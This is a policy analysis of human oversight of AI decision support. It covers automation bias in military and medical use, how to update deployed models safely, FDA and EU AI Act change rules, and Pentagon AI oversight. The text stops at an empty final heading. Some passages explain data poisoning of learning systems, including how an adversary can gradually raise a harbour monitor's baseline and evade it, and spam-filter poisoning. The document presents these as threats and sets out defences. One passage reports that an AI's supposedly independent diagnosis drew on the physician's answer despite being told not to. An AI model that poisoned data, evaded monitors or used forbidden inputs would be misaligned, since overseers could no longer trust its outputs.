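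The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which it treats as a sign of excessive distrust. Judging by the counts, this figure seems to include trials in which people's first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had no reason to change it. The real rate of distrust was probably much lower.

Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

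### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The opposite error happened twice during the invasion of Iraq. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. In April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation used to relying on the automatic settings.

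The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery was operating without links to other units that might have corrected the mistake. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on recognising general threats rather than false alarms. The investigators thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

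A US Defense Science Board review in 2005 likewise found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. It also noted that Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign with about 41,000 coalition flights. At that ratio, most alarms can be false even when errors are rare. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The crews had prepared for a war with many missiles, in which most alarms would have been real.

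### Ways to help people catch errors

People who record their own answer before seeing the AI's can't simply adopt it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested the order with 70 US physicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it after answering scored 82%, which wasn't a significant difference. Physicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher than those who answered first.

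This is weak evidence against judging before seeing the AI's answer, because the AI was usually right, so seeing its answer early helped. The order matters most when the AI is wrong, which the trial didn't test. In the aircraft experiments, everyone answered first, and some still changed their answers to match wrong advice.

Everett and colleagues also found signs that the AI's supposedly independent opinion drew on the physician's answer, which was in the same prompt, even though the AI was instructed not to use it. If so, agreement between the two was weaker evidence than it appeared. Software can prevent this by withholding the person's answer from the AI until it has given its own.

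**Requiring evidence.** A system could require a commander to attach a recent image of a building before approving a strike on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs prompt users to verify outputs independently. An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. The paper also notes that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check, so a link to the original image or lab result may help more than a written explanation.

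Warnings about particular cases can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

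Half of the advice was wrong in that trial, so a red light was often justified. If only 1% of the advice were wrong, most red lights could be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them. The three models may also have been better at detecting planted errors than mistakes they would have made themselves.

The Patriot findings suggest that even a short delay can prevent an error if better information is coming. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, harder rounds raised the rate at which participants switched their answers on AI advice by 3.5 points, but these rounds both hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time, so the effect of time alone is unclear. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled military decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,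 critics warn*. Albergotti reported that Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, had also warned that reliance on machine outputs could bypass human review.

With enough analysts, a team could spend more time on each target without covering fewer targets, but the analysts' reviews would add little if they had only the same old database to consult.

**Training with planted errors.** People become less watchful when a system is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that users made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Planting known errors in routine work makes mistakes common enough that users keep expecting them. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags.

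Planting errors also helps estimate what share of errors people catch. If an operator catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94%. The planted errors should resemble the failures that matter, such as an out-of-date building label, and the software must remove them before anyone can act on them. There is little direct evidence on this method for AI decision support, but trying it takes few resources and gives a command or hospital an estimate it would otherwise lack.

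**Practising the fallback.** A manual procedure helps only if enough people can still carry it out. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq. If Maven failed, those 20 people couldn't do the same work by hand, so the command would have to strike far fewer targets. Commanders who had never practised this might keep using a doubtful system instead. A day's drill with the system off would show how much work the staff can do without it. The fallback also needs its own source of data, since a paper map made from the same database would show the same wrong label.

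### When human review lowers accuracy

Several studies suggest that people using a good system sometimes do worse than the system alone. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 US physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, which isn't a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone also had the highest average score, though not significantly higher than that of the physicians who used it.

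*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that clinicians initially disagreed with an AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments of ear images. In those cases, their final diagnosis was right 96% of the time when they accepted the AI's recommendation and 32% of the time when they rejected it. Across all the assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their errors after seeing the AI's output and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

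A reviewer can correct most of a system's errors and still lower its accuracy. Suppose a system is right on 950 of 1,000 outputs. A reviewer corrects 40 of the 50 errors but also wrongly changes 5% of the correct outputs, or about 48. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94.2%. Now suppose bad inputs reduce the system's accuracy to 70%. Working at the same rates, the reviewer corrects 240 of the 300 errors and wrongly changes 35 of the 700 correct outputs, so accuracy rises to 90.5%.

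This explains much of the disagreement between the two groups of studies. The studies that favour the AI mostly gave it clear, complete cases, while the automation-bias experiments deliberately made its advice wrong. Human review is therefore most useful when inputs are bad, provided reviewers have evidence the system lacks. Reviewers add nothing if they approve every output, and they do harm if they override outputs at random, whether the inputs are good or bad.

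## When should a deployed system be updated, and who should approve the change?

Human reviewers can compensate for a system that has become less reliable, but only while they have enough time and evidence. The lasting remedy is to update the system. But an update may introduce new errors or let an adversary's data into the model, so someone has to decide when a change is worth the risk.

### Five kinds of update

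| Update | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The stated probabilities, but not how the model ranks cases | A stated risk of 20% becomes 10% because better treatment has halved the death rate |
| Scheduled retraining | The model, at fixed intervals | A hospital retrains a model every January on the last three years of records |
| Alarm-triggered retraining | The model, after a monitor detects a problem | A hospital retrains a model after an audit shows that a new guideline has made it wrong |
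| Continuous learning | The model, after every case or batch, without a separate release | A program revises its picture of normal ship traffic every night |
| Vendor replacement | The underlying model, often without a change to the software around it | A supplier switches the language model behind a summary tool |

Recalibration is the smallest of these changes, but it can still affect patients. If software raises an alert for any risk above 15%, patients whose stated risk is recalibrated from 20% to 10% stop triggering alerts. That may be correct, since their risk has fallen. But if it fell because the alerts get them treated, stopping the alerts would raise it again.

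The easiest change for users to miss is the vendor replacing the model. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that a vendor can change a medical system's behaviour by retraining the general-purpose model behind it, without any action by the hospital.

### Why freezing and learning are both risky

A frozen model gets worse as conditions change. The earlier blood-pressure model, for example, would keep applying the old guideline until someone updated the model. According to Afdideh and colleagues, AI medical devices on the market are generally frozen, or "locked", after authorisation.

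A model that learns from live inputs can adapt, but an adversary who supplies some of those inputs can influence what it learns. Suppose a harbour surveillance system flags any boat travelling more than 5 knots above the normal speed, which starts at 10 knots. Each night, the software resets the normal speed to that day's average. An adversary controls a share s of the boats and keeps them 4 knots above normal, so they never trigger a flag. If the other boats still travel at 10 knots, the normal speed eventually rises by

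4s / (1 − s)

If the adversary controls a quarter of the boats, the rise stops at about 1.3 knots because the other boats hold the average down. If it controls three-quarters, the normal speed climbs to 22 knots, and a boat can then travel at 27 knots without being flagged. A system with its normal speed frozen at 10 knots would have flagged the adversary's boats on the second day.

A model that learns enemy behaviour from live observations is especially exposed to deception, because the enemy may supply nearly all the available data about its own forces. In a busy port, by contrast, an adversary rarely controls most of the traffic.

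Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an adversary who supplied only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. One defence they tried measured how each new message affected the filter's accuracy and rejected those that lowered it. This works against poisoned data that lowers accuracy on ordinary messages, but probably not against a backdoor or the kind of poisoning Alber and colleagues tested, which left benchmark scores unchanged.

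Learning from live data can also go wrong without an adversary. In the earlier ECMO example, a model's predictions shaped the records used to retrain it.

### An experiment on when to retrain

Rahman and Tabassum compared four update policies using 1.35 million loans. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans issued before 2010, then tested each policy on the loans issued in each year from 2010 to 2018. They assigned a cost of 5 units to each retraining and 1 unit to each recalibration.

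| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual default rates. Instability is the average year-to-year change in AUROC plus the average year-to-year change in calibration error.

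The triggered policy did nothing when the data had changed little. After a moderate change, it recalibrated the model only if calibration had become poor. After a severe change, it retrained the model, and also recalibrated it if its performance had dropped. In nine years, the policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. These updates would add up to 7 units on the study's cost scale, so the published total of 12 probably also includes the initial training.

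Triggered updates achieved about 62% of the AUROC improvement from yearly retraining, at 27% of the cost. Yearly recalibration left the AUROC almost unchanged, as expected, since it doesn't change how the model ranks cases. It improved calibration on average, but calibration was less steady than when the model was left alone. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each recalibration fitted too closely to noise in a single year's data.

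The experiment is good evidence that retraining helped this model, but much weaker evidence that triggers beat a schedule. Rahman and Tabassum picked the trigger settings by comparing 23 versions on the same nine years, whereas a real lender would have to pick them in advance. The confidence intervals for instability overlap. The interval for the policy without updates, 0.033 to 0.078, doesn't contain that policy's result of 0.032, probably because the method resampled the years out of order, which distorts a measure of year-to-year change.

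The study also assumes that lenders know by the next year which loans have defaulted, although borrowers can default several years into a loan. A hospital or army that learns the true outcomes late would face the same problem.

An alarm alone is a poor reason to retrain, because many shifts are harmless and frequent adjustments can increase errors, as they did in Han and Qu's weather experiment. Dolin and colleagues propose a more careful sequence: confirm that performance has fallen, find the affected patient group, collect labels for it, and recalibrate the model.

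### Steps in a safe update

Engineers should keep new data out of the training set until they have checked its provenance and the correct answers have arrived. They can also cap the share that any one source contributes. In the harbour example, a cap of a quarter would limit the rise in normal speed to 1.3 knots, provided the adversary couldn't pass off its boats as several independent sources. But a model trained on data held for a month is always at least a month behind. That delay hardly matters for a yearly retraining, but it could matter a lot if an enemy changes tactics every week.

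Every new version must pass a fixed set of regression tests, which are cases with known answers, such as a boat at 25 knots that the harbour system must flag. The tests should include past failures and stay out of the training data. Sometimes the tests must change, for instance when a new guideline alters the correct answer. Someone outside the team that trained the model should approve such changes, so that the team can't pass a bad version by rewriting the tests.

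**The team should try the new version alongside the old one.** Both versions receive the same live inputs, but users see only the old version's outputs. Suppose the old version is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 930, because it corrects 60 old errors and makes 30 new ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the 5% significance level, the team would need about 780 labelled cases if it tested both versions on the same cases, compared with about 2,700 in total if it tested each version on different cases.

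Experts also need to label only the cases where the two versions disagree, about 70 of the 780. When the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference between them. A side-by-side trial therefore needs much less labelling than an ordinary audit. Reading the 30 new errors per 1,000 cases also matters, because an update that improves the average could still add errors in the most dangerous cases.

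Side-by-side trials can't reveal errors that both versions make, and a silent trial of the new version can't show how people will react to its outputs. In the test of Epic's second sepsis model, the new version was live while the old one ran silently. This shows how the new version works in practice, but it exposes patients to any new faults.

A new version should be released in stages, first to one hospital or unit, then to more if no serious problems appear. A site that produces 1,000 outputs has a 99% chance of encountering a fault at least once if the fault affects 1 output in 200, but about a 10% chance if it affects 1 in 10,000. The early sites should also differ from each other, since a fault may appear only with a certain scanner or kind of terrain. In war, an adversary may wait for the full release before using a trick that works on the new version.

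Before releasing an update, the organisation should decide which results would make it roll back to the old version and who can order the rollback. It also has to keep the old model running, along with the software and data feeds it needs. Contracts should guarantee access to the old model for a time, because the organisation can't roll back if the vendor has withdrawn it. If an update contained poisoned data, engineers need a record of the data used to train each version so they can find the last clean one.

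The case for this sequence rests mostly on engineering reasoning, and few experiments seem to have measured how much harm it prevents in decision support.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Significant changes to an AI medical device have traditionally required a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get certain changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

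- **Planned modifications:** what the maker intends to change
- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop, test and introduce each change
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The guidance covers the three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing ones, De Novo classification for new types of low- or moderate-risk devices, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

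The latest version, from August 2025, updates guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024. It includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still requires a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not "blanket permission" for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The FDA also listed separate guidance on such plans for all medical devices, with or without AI, to be finalised in 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

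Fibresolve, from the California company IMVARIA, is one device with such a plan. It analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the plan governed the change from version 1 to version 2. The study lists IMVARIA among its affiliations.

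Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a deep breath). If the breathing test is missing, the software uses version 1 instead, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the trial.

The protocol required version 2 to meet the same minimum standards as version 1. It also required statistical evidence that version 2 was "non-inferior", meaning that neither its sensitivity nor its specificity was more than 10 percentage points below version 1's. (Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly clears.) Both versions analysed the same 300 patients.

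| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, but the trial doesn't show that it is better than version 1. The two versions disagreed on only 10 patients. The published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two, a split that could be due to chance.

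The 10-point margin is generous. A drop that large would have meant missing about 8 more of the 83 patients with the disease, or a quarter of those version 1 had found. If a maker compared each new version only with the previous one, several small losses could add up to a large one. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised, as this trial did, prevents that.

IMVARIA had already used the same 300 patients' records, which date from 2005 to 2018, to get version 1 authorised. Reusing them allows a fair comparison of the two versions, but it can't show how either performs on today's patients and scanners. If the company tests many future versions on them, it may pick one that happens to suit those 300 people.

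Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports 43 plans among 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Only 72% of those plans reported all the elements the researchers looked for, which included a way to notify users of changes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024, or 16.7%. If both counts were right, 2023 and 2025 would have had only 15 plans between them, so the studies probably counted differently.

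### The EU's rules on modification

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system must, before it goes on the market, pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that its provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

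This exception resembles the FDA's plan and has a similar weakness. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad definition allows more changes without a new check, which is useful only if the assessor examined the whole range of those changes. An outside body usually assesses medical devices, but providers assess their own systems for most other high-risk uses, such as hiring.

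CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, also describes changes that are hard to classify. An employer might retrain a hiring tool on the latest year's applications, or lower the score needed to reach the shortlist without changing the model. A vendor might replace the underlying language model and considerably change the tool's accuracy. Whether that replacement counts as substantial depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated it.

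Updating linked systems is harder still. In another of CERRE's examples, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how closely the patient is monitored afterwards. Suppose the second system assigns close monitoring to patients whose estimated risk is above 10%, and that this includes 200 of every 1,000 patients. After an update makes the estimates more accurate, only 120 are above the limit. The second system now assigns close monitoring to 80 fewer patients per 1,000, although nobody has changed it. If its designers tuned the 10% limit to the old estimates, it may miss patients who need close monitoring and would have received it before the update.

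An update listed in the first system's change plan probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, so no one would have to reassess the pair. Only the hospital sees both systems at work, so it is the natural party to test them together, but it needs advance notice of the update. Khan and Saeed recommend that the purchase contract require suppliers to provide technical documentation, since a buyer may have no other way to obtain it. An organisation that substantially modifies a system itself can become its legal provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

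The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn from live data to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This rule is meant to prevent loops like the one in the ECMO example. Providers must also take appropriate measures against data poisoning.

These duties don't yet apply. An amending regulation that delays them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. In June 2026 the European Commission was still drafting its guidelines on substantial modification. Systems used only for military purposes are exempt from the Act.

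### The Pentagon's 30-day target

Pentagon policy gives much more weight to speed. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, told its AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. The department must also make deployment within that time a primary criterion when it buys models. The office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily.

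The memo argues that the department can't rely on models that are "months or years old", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing and evaluation among the areas where officials should remove obstacles, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The 30-day passage doesn't specify which tests a new model has to pass.

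In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay". Its text doesn't set a one-month deadline for deployment, although Kane and Chaudhry write that it does. It requires rigorous testing, and it gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods for review. It also bars companies from materially modifying a system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If contracts enforce this, a vendor couldn't quietly replace the model behind a targeting tool, which is a stronger protection than many hospitals have.

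In practice, new models have taken much longer than 30 days to arrive. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. Grok joined the same day. These were first-time additions, so later versions from the same companies may well arrive faster.

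*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both models were cleared to handle sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance concerns the security of the system that hosts the data, not the accuracy of the model's answers, so a model could pass every security check and still treat a planted detail in a report as true.

Claude never joined the portal. After a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems, and in August a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions illegal. Organisations may therefore have to replace a model for reasons unrelated to its performance, and they will do so more safely if they have already tested an alternative.

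### Speed and retesting

Delaying an update can also harm people. Many hospitals, for example, kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after the better second version came out. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. Delay is even harder to defend when an update fixes a weakness that an adversary is already exploiting.

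Kane and Chaudhry argue for retesting. They say that squeezing evaluation into 30 days defeats the purpose of fast adoption, because if nobody has studied how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and work around it. They also note that in May 2026 the Pentagon expanded its list of AI vendors for its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff and facilities.

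A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day, of which the old version gets 100 wrong and the new one 70. Testing takes 30 days, so if the new version is sound, waiting costs 900 extra errors. But suppose there is a probability q that the new version has a hidden fault, which testing would find and which raises the errors to 200 a day. If users take 90 days to notice, immediate release causes 9,000 extra errors. Immediate release is better on average only if

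900 × (1 − q) > 9,000 × q

which means that q must be below about 9%. If a good monitor would find the fault in 9 days, the fault would cause only 900 extra errors, and immediate release would be better for any q below 50%. An organisation that can detect and reverse a bad update quickly can therefore afford to test less beforehand, while one with weak monitoring should test more.

The calculation weights all errors equally, which suits office work better than targeting. Summarising more documents correctly does not make up for a strike on a school. In targeting, one new kind of error should count for far more than a small improvement in average performance.

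The approval required should depend on how much the update changes the system. A hospital or military command could approve a recalibration itself, within limits set in advance. Retraining under a reviewed plan could go ahead once the new version has passed the fixed tests and a side-by-side trial. Old test results don't cover changes as large as replacing the underlying model, adding a new use or switching on continuous learning, so someone independent of both the vendor and the team that wants the update should approve them.

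A thirty-day deadline may be long enough for some tasks. A busy system can collect 780 cases in a day, and experts could check the 70 disagreements within a week. ChatGPT's first uses on GenAI.mil include filling in travel forms, where mistakes do little harm and someone usually notices them. For target ranking, it may take months to learn whether the system identified a building correctly, so a model that met the deadline would go into use before most of the evidence about its performance was available.

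## Who is responsible for monitoring military decision support?

No single American office appears to be responsible for detecting when a bad input or a faulty update has made a targeting system less reliable. At least seven parties share the work. The table is based on law and policy where they exist, and otherwise on the usual division of labour in a defence programme.

| Party | What it should check | What it can see | What it can stop |
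|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Whether its software works as the contract requires | Software faults and usage, as far as classified networks allow | Very little once the system is in use |
| Programme office, which manages the contract | Whether each version meets the requirements | Test results and users' complaints | The purchase or release of a version |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Whether models meet department-wide standards | Reports from programmes | Use of a model on platforms it runs |
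| Operational test office | Whether a system works in realistic conditions | Tests of the programmes it oversees | An inadequate test plan, but not use of the system |
| Intelligence agencies | Whether target data is still true | The sources and age of each entry | Use of an entry, by correcting or removing it |
| Combatant command | Each target before an attack | The system's outputs and the results of strikes | Any strike, or its own use of the system |
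| Congress | Whether the department obeys the law | Reports, briefings and hearings | Funding |

A combatant command is the headquarters that runs operations in a region, as Central Command did in the war with Iran. It can call off a strike and learns the most about results, but its staff see little of how the data and the model produced a recommendation. The DIA knows much more about the data, but its warnings before Minab were only advisory, and Palantir disclaims responsibility for the source data. Optional target vetting was therefore the main check on whether the label still matched the building.

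Vendors have lost some of their control over how the military uses their models. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A company that considers its model too unreliable to rank targets can't rule out that use in the contract. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued by the White House in June, also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that personnel depend on without the government's approval. This rule has a good reason, because a supplier that could switch off a system in the middle of an operation would be a danger. But it also makes the government responsible for discovering whether a model is unfit for a task.

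### What the toolkit and guidebook ask for

The Pentagon already has a good list of what to monitor in its Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of checklists for project teams. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* sets out the steps that follow fielding. Teams should keep testing the system, confirm that its inputs "remain valid and secure", and check that new data doesn't make it worse. They should watch for drift, changes in how people use the system, and users losing their own skills. They should also have procedures for rolling the system back, set conditions for retiring it, and record near misses in a shared repository so other teams can learn from them.

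A team that followed this checklist at every step would cover most of the failures in the earlier sections, including stale target data. However, the checklist gives the same instructions for a small project and a system with 100,000 users. It doesn't set a maximum age for data or an error rate at which a team must act, and it doesn't name an outside office to confirm the work.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for government test teams. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, but the guidebook treats it as part of a continuum that includes "continuous validation" of systems already in the field. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and small changes in input can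 alter them. Frequent changes to a system also make it hard to generalise from any one test. The first edition leaves generative AI testing to later editions, so it offers little specific help with the language model inside Maven.

Both documents are guidance, so a programme that skips a step doesn't break a rule. The toolkit does quote one binding requirement, from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. An approved weapon needs a new senior review when changes take it outside what officials originally approved. These changes include new algorithms, new kinds of target, new operating environments and new enemy countermeasures. The requirement applies only to autonomous weapons, but the same trigger would be sensible for any targeting system, because it covers changes in the world as well as in the software.

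### Does Directive 3000.09 reach decision support?

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) mostly does not cover decision support. It covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", and software that recommends a target to a planner, who then passes the target to a separate missile unit, is not obviously part of a weapon system.

Maven arguably should count as a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive. The directive's definition includes weapons that identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or help prioritise them, provided that a person selects the target, and Maven does similar work. Even if officials accepted this argument, the effect would be smaller than it seems, because the directive exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons from senior review.

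That review requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Three must approve it again before fielding, and two of the offices take part both times. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The requirement covers a drone that chooses its own target but not a system that suggests 1,000 targets a day to human planners.

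The difference in treatment is based on the assumption that a person will catch a decision-support system's errors. The experiments on automation bias cast doubt on this, especially when people have little time or no independent evidence. But planning software can change every few weeks, and if decision support went through the same review, the six high-level approvals for each version would either stop updates or become a formality.

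CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that merges sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the existing definitions. Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. No updated version seems to have been published by early December.

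The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise rules for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The rules would cover operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He said conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another's work, whereas AI may replace much of that process with one that is almost impossible to inspect.

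The House wording, if read broadly, might include an AI weather forecast, since weather influences when aircraft attack. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates, ranks or describes targets. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but warns that loosening restrictions as the technology improves will be the hard part.

### Fewer testers, and a board that can waive tests

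The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation leads an office that Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. The office reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, so it can tell both when a system doesn't work. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. He argued that some of its work was redundant and not required by law. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

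The department also moved in 2025 to close the offices that work on preventing civilian harm. One of them, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, is required by law, so the Pentagon can't formally abolish it without Congress. It can still cut the staff, as it did at Central Command, where one person was left working on civilian harm.

The cuts to testing make errors more likely to reach the field, because testers find out whether a system works before and during its use. The civilian-harm teams helped commands learn from strikes that went wrong, and without them it is less likely that anyone will trace errors to their cause.

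The Department of War created the Barrier Removal Board in a January 2026 memo. The board can waive requirements not set by law, so it could set aside the toolkit and the guidebook. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that the board meets monthly and that its targets include test and evaluation, data sharing, contracting and permission to connect software to military networks.

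The board's position in the department is also awkward. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that the barrier-removal team is in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. The testers who wrote the 2025 guidebook work under the same official, who also receives monthly figures from the AI office on how fast it deploys new systems. An official who receives regular reports on speed and has staff who can waive tests will notice a late release more easily than an unreliable one. Adding a monthly count of errors and rollbacks to the speed figures would help correct this.

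### The case for moving faster

Hegseth argues that delay itself endangers troops. In the Air University account, he says the department now treats barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argues from competition in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*: "Speed defines victory in the AI era." Memorandum 11 states that rivals are already fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that good AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians.

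Minab supports part of this case, because the analyst's note about the school never reached the official target database. A board that forced the two systems to share data in 2020 might have done more to protect the school than another round of testing Maven. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the Pentagon for neglecting evaluation, write that the barriers it removed were "long overdue for removal".

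Yet the policy lists both barriers to data sharing and testing requirements as obstacles. The argument for speed is much stronger for data sharing, which gives commanders more information about a target, than for waiving tests, which leaves them with less information about the system that describes the target. Data sharing could be accelerated without changing the tests of targeting software.

Fewer rules also haven't always led to faster adoption. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not explained their status. They argue that the most important factor is how widely a military can use a technology, which depends on trained staff, computing facilities and evaluation as much as on permission.

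### What Memorandum 11 leaves out

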